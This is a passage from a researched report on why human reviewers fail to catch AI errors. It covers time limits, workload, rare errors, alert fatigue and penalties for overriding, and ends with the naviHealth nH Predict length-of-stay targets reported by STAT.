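**Reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still separating the final estimate from the AI's)**

The two formulas give the same result whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's. They give different results when someone moves away from the advice. If a pathologist goes from 20% to 15% after the AI estimates 40%, the basic formula gives −0.25, while the adjusted one gives 5 ÷ (5 + 25), or about 0.17, which counts as mild reliance. People's estimates of the same image would vary over two weeks even without an AI, and perhaps more when they are rushed, so part of the measured reliance could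 be noise.

A separate analysis makes it less likely that the whole increase was noise. The researchers used a regression to measure how strongly people's final answers followed their own first estimates and the AI's. With the countdown, the figure for the AI's estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the figure for people's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites research suggesting that a weight of about a half is roughly right for independent, well-meant advice, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's view. The pathologists were also fairly good at telling better advice from worse. In the regression, the AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than theirs and 0.30 when it was further away. The 0.30 is still too high, since the right weight for worse advice is usually close to zero.

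Weight of advice works for numerical estimates, such as a percentage or a sum of money. A reviewer who can only approve or deny a claim can't move partway toward the AI's answer, so for such decisions researchers count how often people switch to that answer.

### Where the experiments disagree

The claim that people rely more on automation when they are short of time predates current AI systems. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more. Their results improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it was unreliable.

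*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes how a time limit can help. In earlier work by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. With less time, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it did. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the search targets were to find, and found that this benefit was smaller for easy targets.

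Later luggage-screening experiments found that time pressure did not improve performance. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. In their first experiment, the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, and the shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid. In their second experiment, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working without an aid.

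*Stuck on Suggestions* cites that work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. But that work's main results concern performance, and people can perform worse under time pressure without changing how much they rely on the aid. The 2021 luggage experiment supports a more cautious reading, since it found no sign that the five-second group relied on the aid more or less than the ten-second group did.

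#### Matching faces

An experiment on identity checks shows why people can switch to a system's answer more often without trusting it more blindly. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces vanished, people said whether the two photos showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. The participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

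| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |

(The figures in the second column follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.)

Cutting the time people had to view the faces from ten seconds to two lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points before they received the advice, but by only 2.2 points afterwards. People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces briefly. Hua and colleagues point out that these people also had more wrong answers to change, so they would have disagreed with an accurate system more often even if their attitude to it was the same.

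The system gave two wrong answers in each of the three conditions. After people saw the advice, their accuracy on those face pairs fell by 31% of its starting value with ten seconds, 45% with five and 44% with two. This pattern is consistent with time pressure making people worse at resisting wrong advice, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and two errors per condition provide very little evidence. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, the researchers found the same general pattern, which was also not significant.

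People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. When the system was wrong, people who had called that answer a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had said they were definitely right.

#### Programmers with one hour or four

Most of these experiments give people seconds, but *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave 40 experienced freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a small web application with whatever AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each person's screen and keystrokes and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the AI saved, so a job that would have taken 100 steps without AI and took 60 with it scores 0.4.

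The score averaged 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. The one-hour group reused the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group. They rejected it in 15.6% of interactions, compared with 22.8% in the four-hour group. Other measures, including the share of the final code written by AI and the programmers' own ratings of mental effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

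These results are weaker evidence than they look. Padmakumar and colleagues were testing a new score and treated it as established that time pressure increases reliance, citing, among others, a 2024 study by Swaroop and colleagues on the trade-off between accuracy and time. They then judged the score partly by whether it showed that increase. The programmers may also have used the AI more because an hour was too short to write everything themselves, which isn't the same as failing to check its work.

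### What could explain the different results

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single explanation accounts for all of them.

| Experiment | Task | Time allowed | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Finding targets from a simulated drone | Less or more | More reliance, which helped with a reliable aid and hurt with an unreliable one |
| Rieger and Manzey, advice first | Screening luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Worse performance with or without an aid |
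| Rieger and Manzey, advice second | Screening luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Worse performance only without an aid |
| Rieger and colleagues | Screening luggage | 5 or 10 seconds | Worse accuracy, no change in reliance |
| Hua and colleagues | Matching faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | More switching, slightly lower final accuracy |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Estimating tumour cells | 10 seconds or no limit | More reliance, no significant change in accuracy with AI |
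| Padmakumar and colleagues | Writing software | 1 or 4 hours | More work handed to the AI |

Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found more reliance on the aid because they put people under much greater time pressure, which may have left them little choice but to follow it. A five-second limit still allowed people to search much of a bag. If this is right, the effect of a limit depends on how far it falls short of the time a proper check takes.

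When a case is easy to check, people have less reason to rely on advice, even in a hurry. Tunstall and Rice found a smaller benefit with easy targets, and the effects in the face-matching research reached significance only with the harder set of faces. Both results fit this explanation. The luggage screeners had a fairly easy task, which may be another reason they didn't rely on the aid. For an insurer, the danger would then be greatest in the cases that take longest to check, and a flat time limit cuts the review time for those cases the most.

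The two experiments by Rieger and Manzey suggest that advice makes up for a rushed inspection only if people form their own view before seeing it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two orders were tested in separate experiments. The face-matching results are consistent with this pattern, since people answered first and the advice then recovered more than half of the accuracy they had lost to the shorter viewing time.

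The effect of a time limit may also depend on whether reviewers lose time before or after they see the AI's recommendation. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to examine a case before seeing its suggestion. Having enough time after the suggestion helped them evaluate it and made them less likely to follow it blindly. A limit on the whole case doesn't control how reviewers divide their time between the two stages. Most queues show the recommendation immediately, so reviewers have no time to examine the case first, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a step-by-step procedure. Changing this order is a matter of interface design and has its own drawbacks.

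In the 2021 luggage experiment, the aid was right 85% of the time, compared with 88.3% for people working without it. Relying on it more would have been a mistake, and participants did not do so. In the face-matching experiment, the system was far more accurate than the participants, who scored 77.6% to 79.8% with its help but would have scored 92.3% if they had accepted all its answers.

Accuracy affects the harm from a time limit more clearly than it affects reliance. In the earlier example, an insurer has 1,000 claims, and its reviewers catch 60% of wrong recommendations but wrongly override 2% of correct ones. Suppose a shorter limit makes them follow the AI more closely, so they catch only 30% of its errors but wrongly override just 0.5% of its correct recommendations, while the cost of each mistake stays the same.

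| AI error rate | Harm with the longer limit | Harm with the shorter limit | Harm with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13,800 | $18,450 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $5,960 | $4,490 | $5,000 |

With the less accurate AI, the shorter limit adds $4,650 of harm. With the more accurate one, it reduces harm by $1,470, because the careful reviewers did more damage with wrong overrides than the hurried ones do by missing errors. These rates are invented, and the result would reverse if missed errors were unusually expensive. But the example shows that a lower catch rate alone does not prove that a time limit is too short.

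### How far a laboratory time limit resembles a quota

A countdown limits the time for each case, while a quota of 100 cases a day lets reviewers spend 30 seconds on an easy case and save time for a hard one. A quota should therefore be less damaging than a countdown with the same average time per case. But reviewers can fall behind on a quota, and someone with 40 cases left and an hour to go is under more pressure than the average suggests. The pathology researchers warn that deadlines in their field come from the volume of samples, so their countdown may not reproduce how pathologists behave at work.

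Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, tested something closer to a quota, though without an AI. People had to finish a block of face pairs in a set time and could use on-screen displays to decide how long to spend on each pair. The average time allowed per pair ranged from ten seconds down to two. Accuracy fell once the target reached about four seconds, even though people could spend longer on the harder pairs. Accuracy also declined as the session went on, whatever the time target, and people became too ready to say that two faces matched.

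That decline would matter in a workplace, where a shift lasts far longer than an experiment. Hua's participants took about 22 minutes on average, and the luggage screeners took about an hour. People check differently when they handle a full day of cases in which the system is almost always right, and none of these participants had to do that.

The participants are different too, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. Experience may help, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but it does not remove the effect of time. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which both novices and professional facial examiners matched faces less accurately after two seconds than after thirty.

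Participants in laboratory studies also rarely face a penalty for disagreeing with the software. In an office where every override means extra paperwork, a modest time limit could do more harm than the same limit did in an experiment.

The biggest difference is probably the task. Most of these experiments involved looking at a single image, and nobody had to find a clause in a policy or compare a bill with a 200-page record. A person can learn something useful from a face within a second, but a reviewer has to open a file before learning anything from it.

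A short limit can still be harmless. Hua and colleagues report that people with no time limit typically take five or six seconds to match a pair of faces. In one of the studies they cite, accuracy was close to 90% with either unlimited time or two seconds, and dropped to about 60% only when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second. People in that study evidently didn't need most of the time they would normally take. But in Hua's own experiment, where the faces were harder to match, two seconds was too short.

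An organisation can look for the same pattern in its own work by extending the timing study it uses to plan staffing. It would randomly assign similar cases to time limits such as three, six and twelve minutes, include known wrong recommendations in each group, and compare how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly override. If reviewers normally work to a daily quota, the limit should cover whole batches. The organisation would need nearly 400 reviews of wrong recommendations at each time limit to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence. By comparison, each half of the pathology experiment had 19 overturned judgements.

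## What heavy workloads and rare errors do to checking

Checking can also fail when nobody limits the time for a case. Reviewers may have other work to do or find checking laborious. They may see too few errors to keep looking for them, or come to trust a system that has been right for weeks. These causes often occur together, and more time per case won't fix all of them.

### Competing tasks

People who watch an automated system while doing something else tend to focus on the work that stops without them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

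The software found the same share of malfunctions throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent software were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was.

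A claims reviewer who also answers the phone may skip checks during calls, because a caller notices inattention at once but nobody notices a skipped check. During busy phone hours, a manager would see approvals continue at the usual pace, with shorter review times. A staffing plan that counts those hours as full checking time overstates how much checking the team can do.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, found automation bias in people doing a single task, although researchers had long believed it occurred only when people had several tasks at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and checking the automation was complicated. Few of the studies tested the bias for statistical significance against a control condition, so the pattern is suggestive. But most reviewers are diagnosing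 rather than monitoring, so relieving them of other duties may not be enough to prevent the bias.

### The effort of checking

When it takes a lot of time and effort to find out whether a recommendation is right, people have a reason to accept an answer that is probably correct. Suppose each check takes six minutes and the reviewer never misses an error. On average, the reviewer will find one error per hour if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only one every five hours if it is wrong 2% of the time.

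In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine imaginary patients and a list of medicines to prescribe for each. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts, and in others it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the rest it failed to mention the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check them in a drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

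| Alerts | Missed the prescribing error | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts did a lot of harm, but the students were poor at finding errors alone, and correct alerts helped them greatly. If these rates held for any mix of right and wrong alerts, the software would reduce missed errors overall unless it was wrong in more than about 59% of scenarios. But if it wrongly warned against a safe medicine in more than about 4% of scenarios, patients would miss out on more safe medicines than they would without the software.

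Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used logs from the same experiment to measure how much the students checked. In scenarios where they opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. The researchers varied the alerts, so the alerts probably caused the drop in reading. Students who read more also made fewer mistakes, but this may be because they were more careful people.

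The students also spent less time reading about each medicine when the list was longer. Combining the typical time per list with the share spent reading gives roughly 18 seconds of reading per medicine on lists of three and 8 seconds on lists of eight, although nobody had set a deadline. Surprisingly, the students made no more mistakes on the long lists, or when the researchers interrupted them.

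Of the students who opened the reference page contradicting a false alarm, 45.9% obeyed the alarm anyway. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that students who missed errors the software had not flagged experienced less mental load than the others, which suggests that they were putting in less effort rather than being overloaded. A log showing that a reviewer opened a file therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked it.

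The same problem arises outside medicine. *Check the box!*, a study of software that shortlists job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the software's output.

If reviewers in a claims queue approve cases that require the full medical record almost as fast as cases that require only a code comparison, that would be a sign that checking takes too much effort. The obvious remedy is to make checking easier, for example by linking each proposed denial to the policy clause and the page of the record behind it. Written explanations may not have the same effect. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people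 have a good reason to scrutinise the output.

### When the error is in plain sight

Reviewers may leave an error uncorrected even when checking takes very little effort. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark one piece of student work each. Every teacher saw a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the student's five answers were correct. The proposed mark was too harsh when four answers were correct, since the fair mark was 8, and too lenient when only one was correct, since the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly described the proposed mark as a colleague's or an AI system's.

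They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

| Proposed mark | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%, or 0.30 points, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.50. This estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and location. Without those adjustments, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

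For anyone designing a review, the size of the remaining error matters more than the effect of the label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark left almost half of the three-point error in place, and those who thought an AI had given it left only slightly more. Under both labels, teachers corrected even less of the lenient error. No group marked the work without seeing a proposed mark, so some of the remaining error may reflect honest disagreement about what the work deserved. But the pattern resembles anchoring, in which people move towards the right answer and stop too soon.

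In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that teachers defer to a harsh AI in particular because people read strictness as competence. The statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to the grader's perceived ability. However, Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, and they call this evidence suggestive.

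The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that technical confidence makes someone a better reviewer.

The experiment didn't vary workload or time, and the researchers say that fatigue and time pressure could either increase reliance on AI or prompt more independent judgement. The experiment still gives insurers a reason to measure how often reviewers catch wrongful denials separately from how often they catch wrongful approvals. When the output is an amount of money, insurers should also look for corrections that go in the right direction but are too small.

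### Errors that rarely turn up

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Breast screening is a good place to study it because few of the women screened have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates the number at three or four in every 1,000 in North America.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, so cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, when half had cancer. Readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session. The cancers were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search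 performance* cites this study for miss rates as high as 30%.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory simulation of a baggage check in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

When targets are rare, people miss more of them partly because they learn to stop searching early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that many misses occur because the person never looked at the target. People also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, this usually means fewer false alarms as well as more misses. In a review queue, reviewers would make fewer wrong overrides but also catch fewer errors.

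Giving reviewers more time may not help them catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one remedy, mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations deliberately placed in a queue to test reviewers, also make errors less rare.

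The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. These studies also involve searching images. Someone comparing a bill with an insurance policy has a list of things to compare, and may be less inclined to stop early if the procedure requires checking every item.

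AI can make the targets rarer still. If software flagged nine in ten cancers, a radiologist checking only the unflagged images would have about one cancer to find in every 3,000 images. A manager of this queue would probably see review times and overrides decline together, just as they would if the reviewers were simply becoming more efficient.

### Long runs of correct advice

The prevalence effect occurs even when people receive no advice. After a run of correct recommendations, reviewers can also come to believe that the system doesn't need checking.

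*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 24 people used the same kind of flight simulator. The software had to find 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. It always found 14 for some participants, always found nine for others, and alternated between the two for the rest. People with the alternating software soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while those with consistent software caught far fewer.

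Surprisingly, whether the consistent software found 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference, though with so few participants the researchers could easily have missed an effect. People whose software found nine had seven failures to notice every ten minutes, so rarity can't explain why they did badly. The researchers had predicted the difference between consistent and alternating software because they thought people form a view of a system when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the system keeps behaving the same way.

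Heavy workloads could reinforce this habit. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it. This is conjecture, since the study's participants had only one task.

Every radiologist in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch's team saw the same ten correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment can't show how much such a run matters.

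The way a system presents its advice may also matter. Spatola reports from his own research that systems designed for quick results, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping people think through a problem, were associated with greater reliance over time. When these systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola's article gives no figures for either effect, so a manager can't use it to decide how much speed to give up for better checking. His findings do suggest that a week-long trial could miss the problem, because it would record the time saved before the reliance had developed.

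If heavy workloads and rare errors led reviewers to check less carefully, the override rate would fall in the months after launch even though the AI's error rate stayed the same. The override rate could also fall because reviewers had learned which of their objections were mistaken. Rereading a sample of recent approvals would show which explanation was right.

### Too many false alarms

Reviewers can also develop alert fatigue, in which they receive so many false or trivial warnings that they begin to dismiss true ones. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, describes a ward nurse who receives a third sepsis alert in one night for patients who seem stable. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse dismisses the alert by reflex. The scene is an illustration rather than data, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible.

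Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients are developing sepsis. An alarm detects 18 of them and wrongly goes off for 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. The alarm is fairly accurate, yet 49 of its 67 alerts are false. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 73% of the time but would miss all 18 patients the alarm had detected.

*Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients* (Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues, 2017) observes that prescribing software reduces errors but becomes less effective when doctors receive many alerts and reject them indiscriminately. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026). About 86% of the studies reported favourable results, usually on short-term measures, but the review also found that frequent false alarms increased the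 burden of checking.

A high share of false alarms doesn't produce fatigue immediately. The students in the prescribing experiment could receive up to six alerts each, half of them false, and they still followed most of the correct alerts and most of the false ones. Fatigue may take weeks to build up, or it may depend on people finding out that the alerts were false.

A high override rate is a warning sign for a manager, though it could be mistaken for independent judgement. Zenziper Straichman and colleagues compared how often doctors accepted different types of alert in different departments, and any organisation can do the same with its logs. If reviewers dismiss warnings of a lethal interaction as quickly and as often as trivial ones, they have probably stopped reading them. Telling them to be more vigilant would do little about the cause. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce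 the number of false ones but would also miss some real cases.

### A better AI with worse checking

Most of these causes predict that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as an AI improves. Suppose an insurer replaces a system that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 30%:

| Per 1,000 cases | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
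| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 70 | 6 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 30 | 14 |

The reviewers catch a much smaller share of errors, but fewer than half as many get past them. Even if they caught none, the new system would leave 20 errors, compared with the 30 that good reviewers missed before. A manager who judged the change by the catch rate alone would reject an improvement.

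Reviewers may be only partly to blame for the drop in the catch rate. If the new AI has stopped making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to spot.

Reviewers get less experience of errors with the new AI. At six minutes per case and six productive hours a day, each reviewer handles 60 cases a day. With the old AI, a reviewer caught about four errors a day. With the new one, a reviewer catches about one every three days, and on 30% of days the queue contains no errors. Reviewers who judged the new AI by the errors they caught would think it was wrong 0.6% of the time, less than a third of the true rate, and would therefore have a reason to check even less.

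The review is also worth much less than it was. Checking 1,000 cases takes 100 hours, so reviewers used to catch an error about every hour and a half and now catch one almost every 17 hours. In the earlier example, a missed error cost $500 and a wrong override cost $200. If reviewers still wrongly override 2% of correct recommendations, the new AI leads to $10,920 of total harm with the review and $10,000 without it. If rarer errors also make reviewers less ready to object, and wrong overrides fall to 0.5%, harm with the review is $7,980. The review then prevents about $2,000 of harm for 100 hours of work, or about $20 an hour.

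Even with fewer missed errors per case, the total harm from them would rise if the remaining errors each did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as the old ones, or if the insurer used the cheaper process to handle more than about 2,140 cases for every 1,000 it handled before.

A sudden fault in the AI would be worse. If a software update pushed the error rate back to 10% and reviewers still caught only 30% of errors, they would miss 70 per 1,000 decisions, more than twice as many as with the old system. They might become more alert once they noticed the change, but the flight simulator experiment suggests they might not fully recover. When Parasuraman's team switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with consistent software improved but never caught up with the others.

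## Setting targets and sanctions for reviewers

A reviewer who has found an error still has to decide whether to act on it. Most procedures leave that decision to the reviewer, so the organisation can truthfully tell its customers that a person has the final say. But it can also score reviewers on how closely they follow the system, demand an explanation whenever they depart from it, and dismiss those who do so too often. These practices are compatible with procedures that give reviewers the final decision but don't restrict how the organisation may penalise them for it.

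### When an override is worth the trouble

A simple model shows how much those costs can matter. A reviewer overrides a recommendation when:

**Chance that it is wrong × value of correcting it > extra time + expected penalty**

All the amounts are in the same arbitrary units and reflect what the reviewer cares about, which may differ from what the organisation or the customer cares about. Dividing both sides by the value gives the threshold, the level of suspicion at which a reviewer starts to override:

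**Threshold = (extra time + expected penalty) ÷ value of correcting the error**

Suppose correcting an error is worth 10 and the extra time needed for an override is valued at 2. Overriding is then worthwhile if the decision is more than 20% likely to be wrong. An expected penalty of 5 for overriding raises that threshold to 70%, so a reviewer who thinks a denial is 60% likely to be wrong will let it stand.

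The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of receiving it. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 has the same effect as a certain loss of 5, so a manager can change how a whole team behaves by punishing only a few people. At an expected penalty of 8, the threshold for overriding reaches 100%, and reviewers never override even though the procedure allows them to.

A high threshold also discourages checking. If reading a file could raise a reviewer's suspicion from 5% to at most 60%, and the threshold is 70%, the reviewer has no reason to open it.

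Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The reviewer can tell roughly which ones are doubtful. 900 recommendations have a 1% chance of being wrong, 60 have a 25% chance, 20 have a 50% chance and 20 have an 80% chance. As in the earlier examples, a missed error costs $500 and a wrong override costs $200.

| Expected penalty | Threshold | Errors caught | Wrong overrides | Total harm |
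|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 41 of 50 | 59 | $16,300 |
| 2 | 40% | 26 of 50 | 14 | $14,800 |
| 5 | 70% | 16 of 50 | 4 | $17,800 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 of 50 | 0 | $25,000 |

A small penalty reduces the total harm here. The simple model does not count the harm from wrong overrides, so a reviewer who faces no penalty overrides too readily. In the group with a 25% chance of error, that reviewer rejects 45 sound recommendations to correct 15 wrong ones. Some pressure to agree can therefore be useful, but a penalty of 5 does more harm than no penalty.

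Reviewers respond to the penalty they expect, so a manager can't determine its size from a policy document. Reviewers form their expectations from their targets, what their supervisors ask about and what has happened to colleagues.

### naviHealth and nH Predict

The best-documented case of pressure to agree concerns naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several private Medicare insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in May 2020. The group also owns UnitedHealthcare, the insurer whose committee approved tools partly because they saved review time. Most public information about naviHealth's targets comes from a 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They relied on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

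naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. A care coordinator, who is usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation. The coordinator also answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software then looks for similar people in a database of six million past patients and produces an expected length of stay, a discharge date and an estimate of the therapy required. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted 17 days.

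That figure reflects how long similar people stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. At the time of STAT's report, naviHealth had published no study of the predictions' accuracy. Testing them later is difficult because if an insurer ends stays on the predicted date, its records will match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave.

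Several former employees nevertheless found the software useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. They objected that, after the takeover, managers turned the predicted date from a guide into a target staff had to meet.

#### What the target measured

According to documents Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told coordinators in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%.

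naviHealth applied the target to the total days for a group of patients, not to each patient. If the software allotted ten people 100 days between them, they could stay 101 days in total. One coordinator's 2023 goals document listed the target as a personal goal, but a company spokesperson said that the 1% figure came from company-wide data and that naviHealth did not apply it to the care of individual patients.

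If the margin applied to each patient, someone with a predicted stay of 17 days could exceed it by only about four hours at 1%, or about twelve hours at 3%. That patient could not stay even one extra day, so the prediction would in effect set the length of stay.

The target leaves some room for judgement if it applies to a total across patients. Ten patients with 17-day predictions could stay 171.7 days between them. If one needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to leave almost a day early on average. A coordinator could grant the long stay only by shortening other patients' stays or missing the target.

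Luck also plays a part when the total covers only one coordinator's patients. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays typically vary by eight days either way (the standard deviation). One coordinator told STAT of having 27 patients at a time, which at 17 days each means roughly 50 completed stays a month. Even if this coordinator did nothing wrong, random variation would often push the total over the limit:

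| Stays in the total | Chance of exceeding 3% | Chance of exceeding 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator, one month (50) | 33% | 44% |
| One coordinator, one year (600) | 6% | 30% |
| Whole company (50,000) | Almost none | Almost none |

The eight-day figure is an assumption, but any realistic figure gives the same pattern. A 1% margin is a reasonable check on whether forecasts run high or low across the whole company, but a single coordinator has close to an even chance of missing it in any given month. To be 90% sure of meeting it every month, the coordinator would have to keep stays about 7.5% shorter than predicted, which is more than a day per patient. A coordinator whose patients were sicker than the software recognised would have to cut stays further.

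The narrower margin may have tightened the target less than it appears to. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient goes home early or soon returns to hospital, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. A patient who returned to hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17 would free up 14 days for the coordinator's other patients. So a readmission would help the coordinator meet the target, even though it might be a sign that something had gone wrong.

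#### Reported discipline

Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. As early as 2021, managers questioned whether coordinators who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Supervisors also tracked how many of each coordinator's patients appealed and asked what the coordinator could have done to prevent the appeals.

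The only named example is Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist. naviHealth fired Lynch in spring 2023, after a performance plan, for filing paperwork late and missing goals that included the length-of-stay target. Lynch blamed the late paperwork on the number of patients. Missing the length-of-stay target was one of the reasons for the firing, which is enough to make other coordinators expect a penalty, but the case doesn't show that it was a sufficient reason on its own.

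A training document also prepared staff for arguments with nursing homes. If a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, it told coordinators to explain that the software had compared the patient with similar people and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Asking this question makes the prediction the default unless the nursing home can disprove it, though it is a fair question for a nurse who has the evidence to hand.

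#### UnitedHealth's position

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to refuse care or giving staff incentives to do so. It told STAT that it judges clinicians on many factors and that missing the target only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. naviHealth describes nH Predict as a care-support tool for drawing up personalised plans.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account, supported by sworn statements from managers. The prediction helps coordinators arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves. It also helps them decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage, although they can choose another date. Coordinators can approve a longer stay, but if they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical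 director. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and they use Medicare's criteria.

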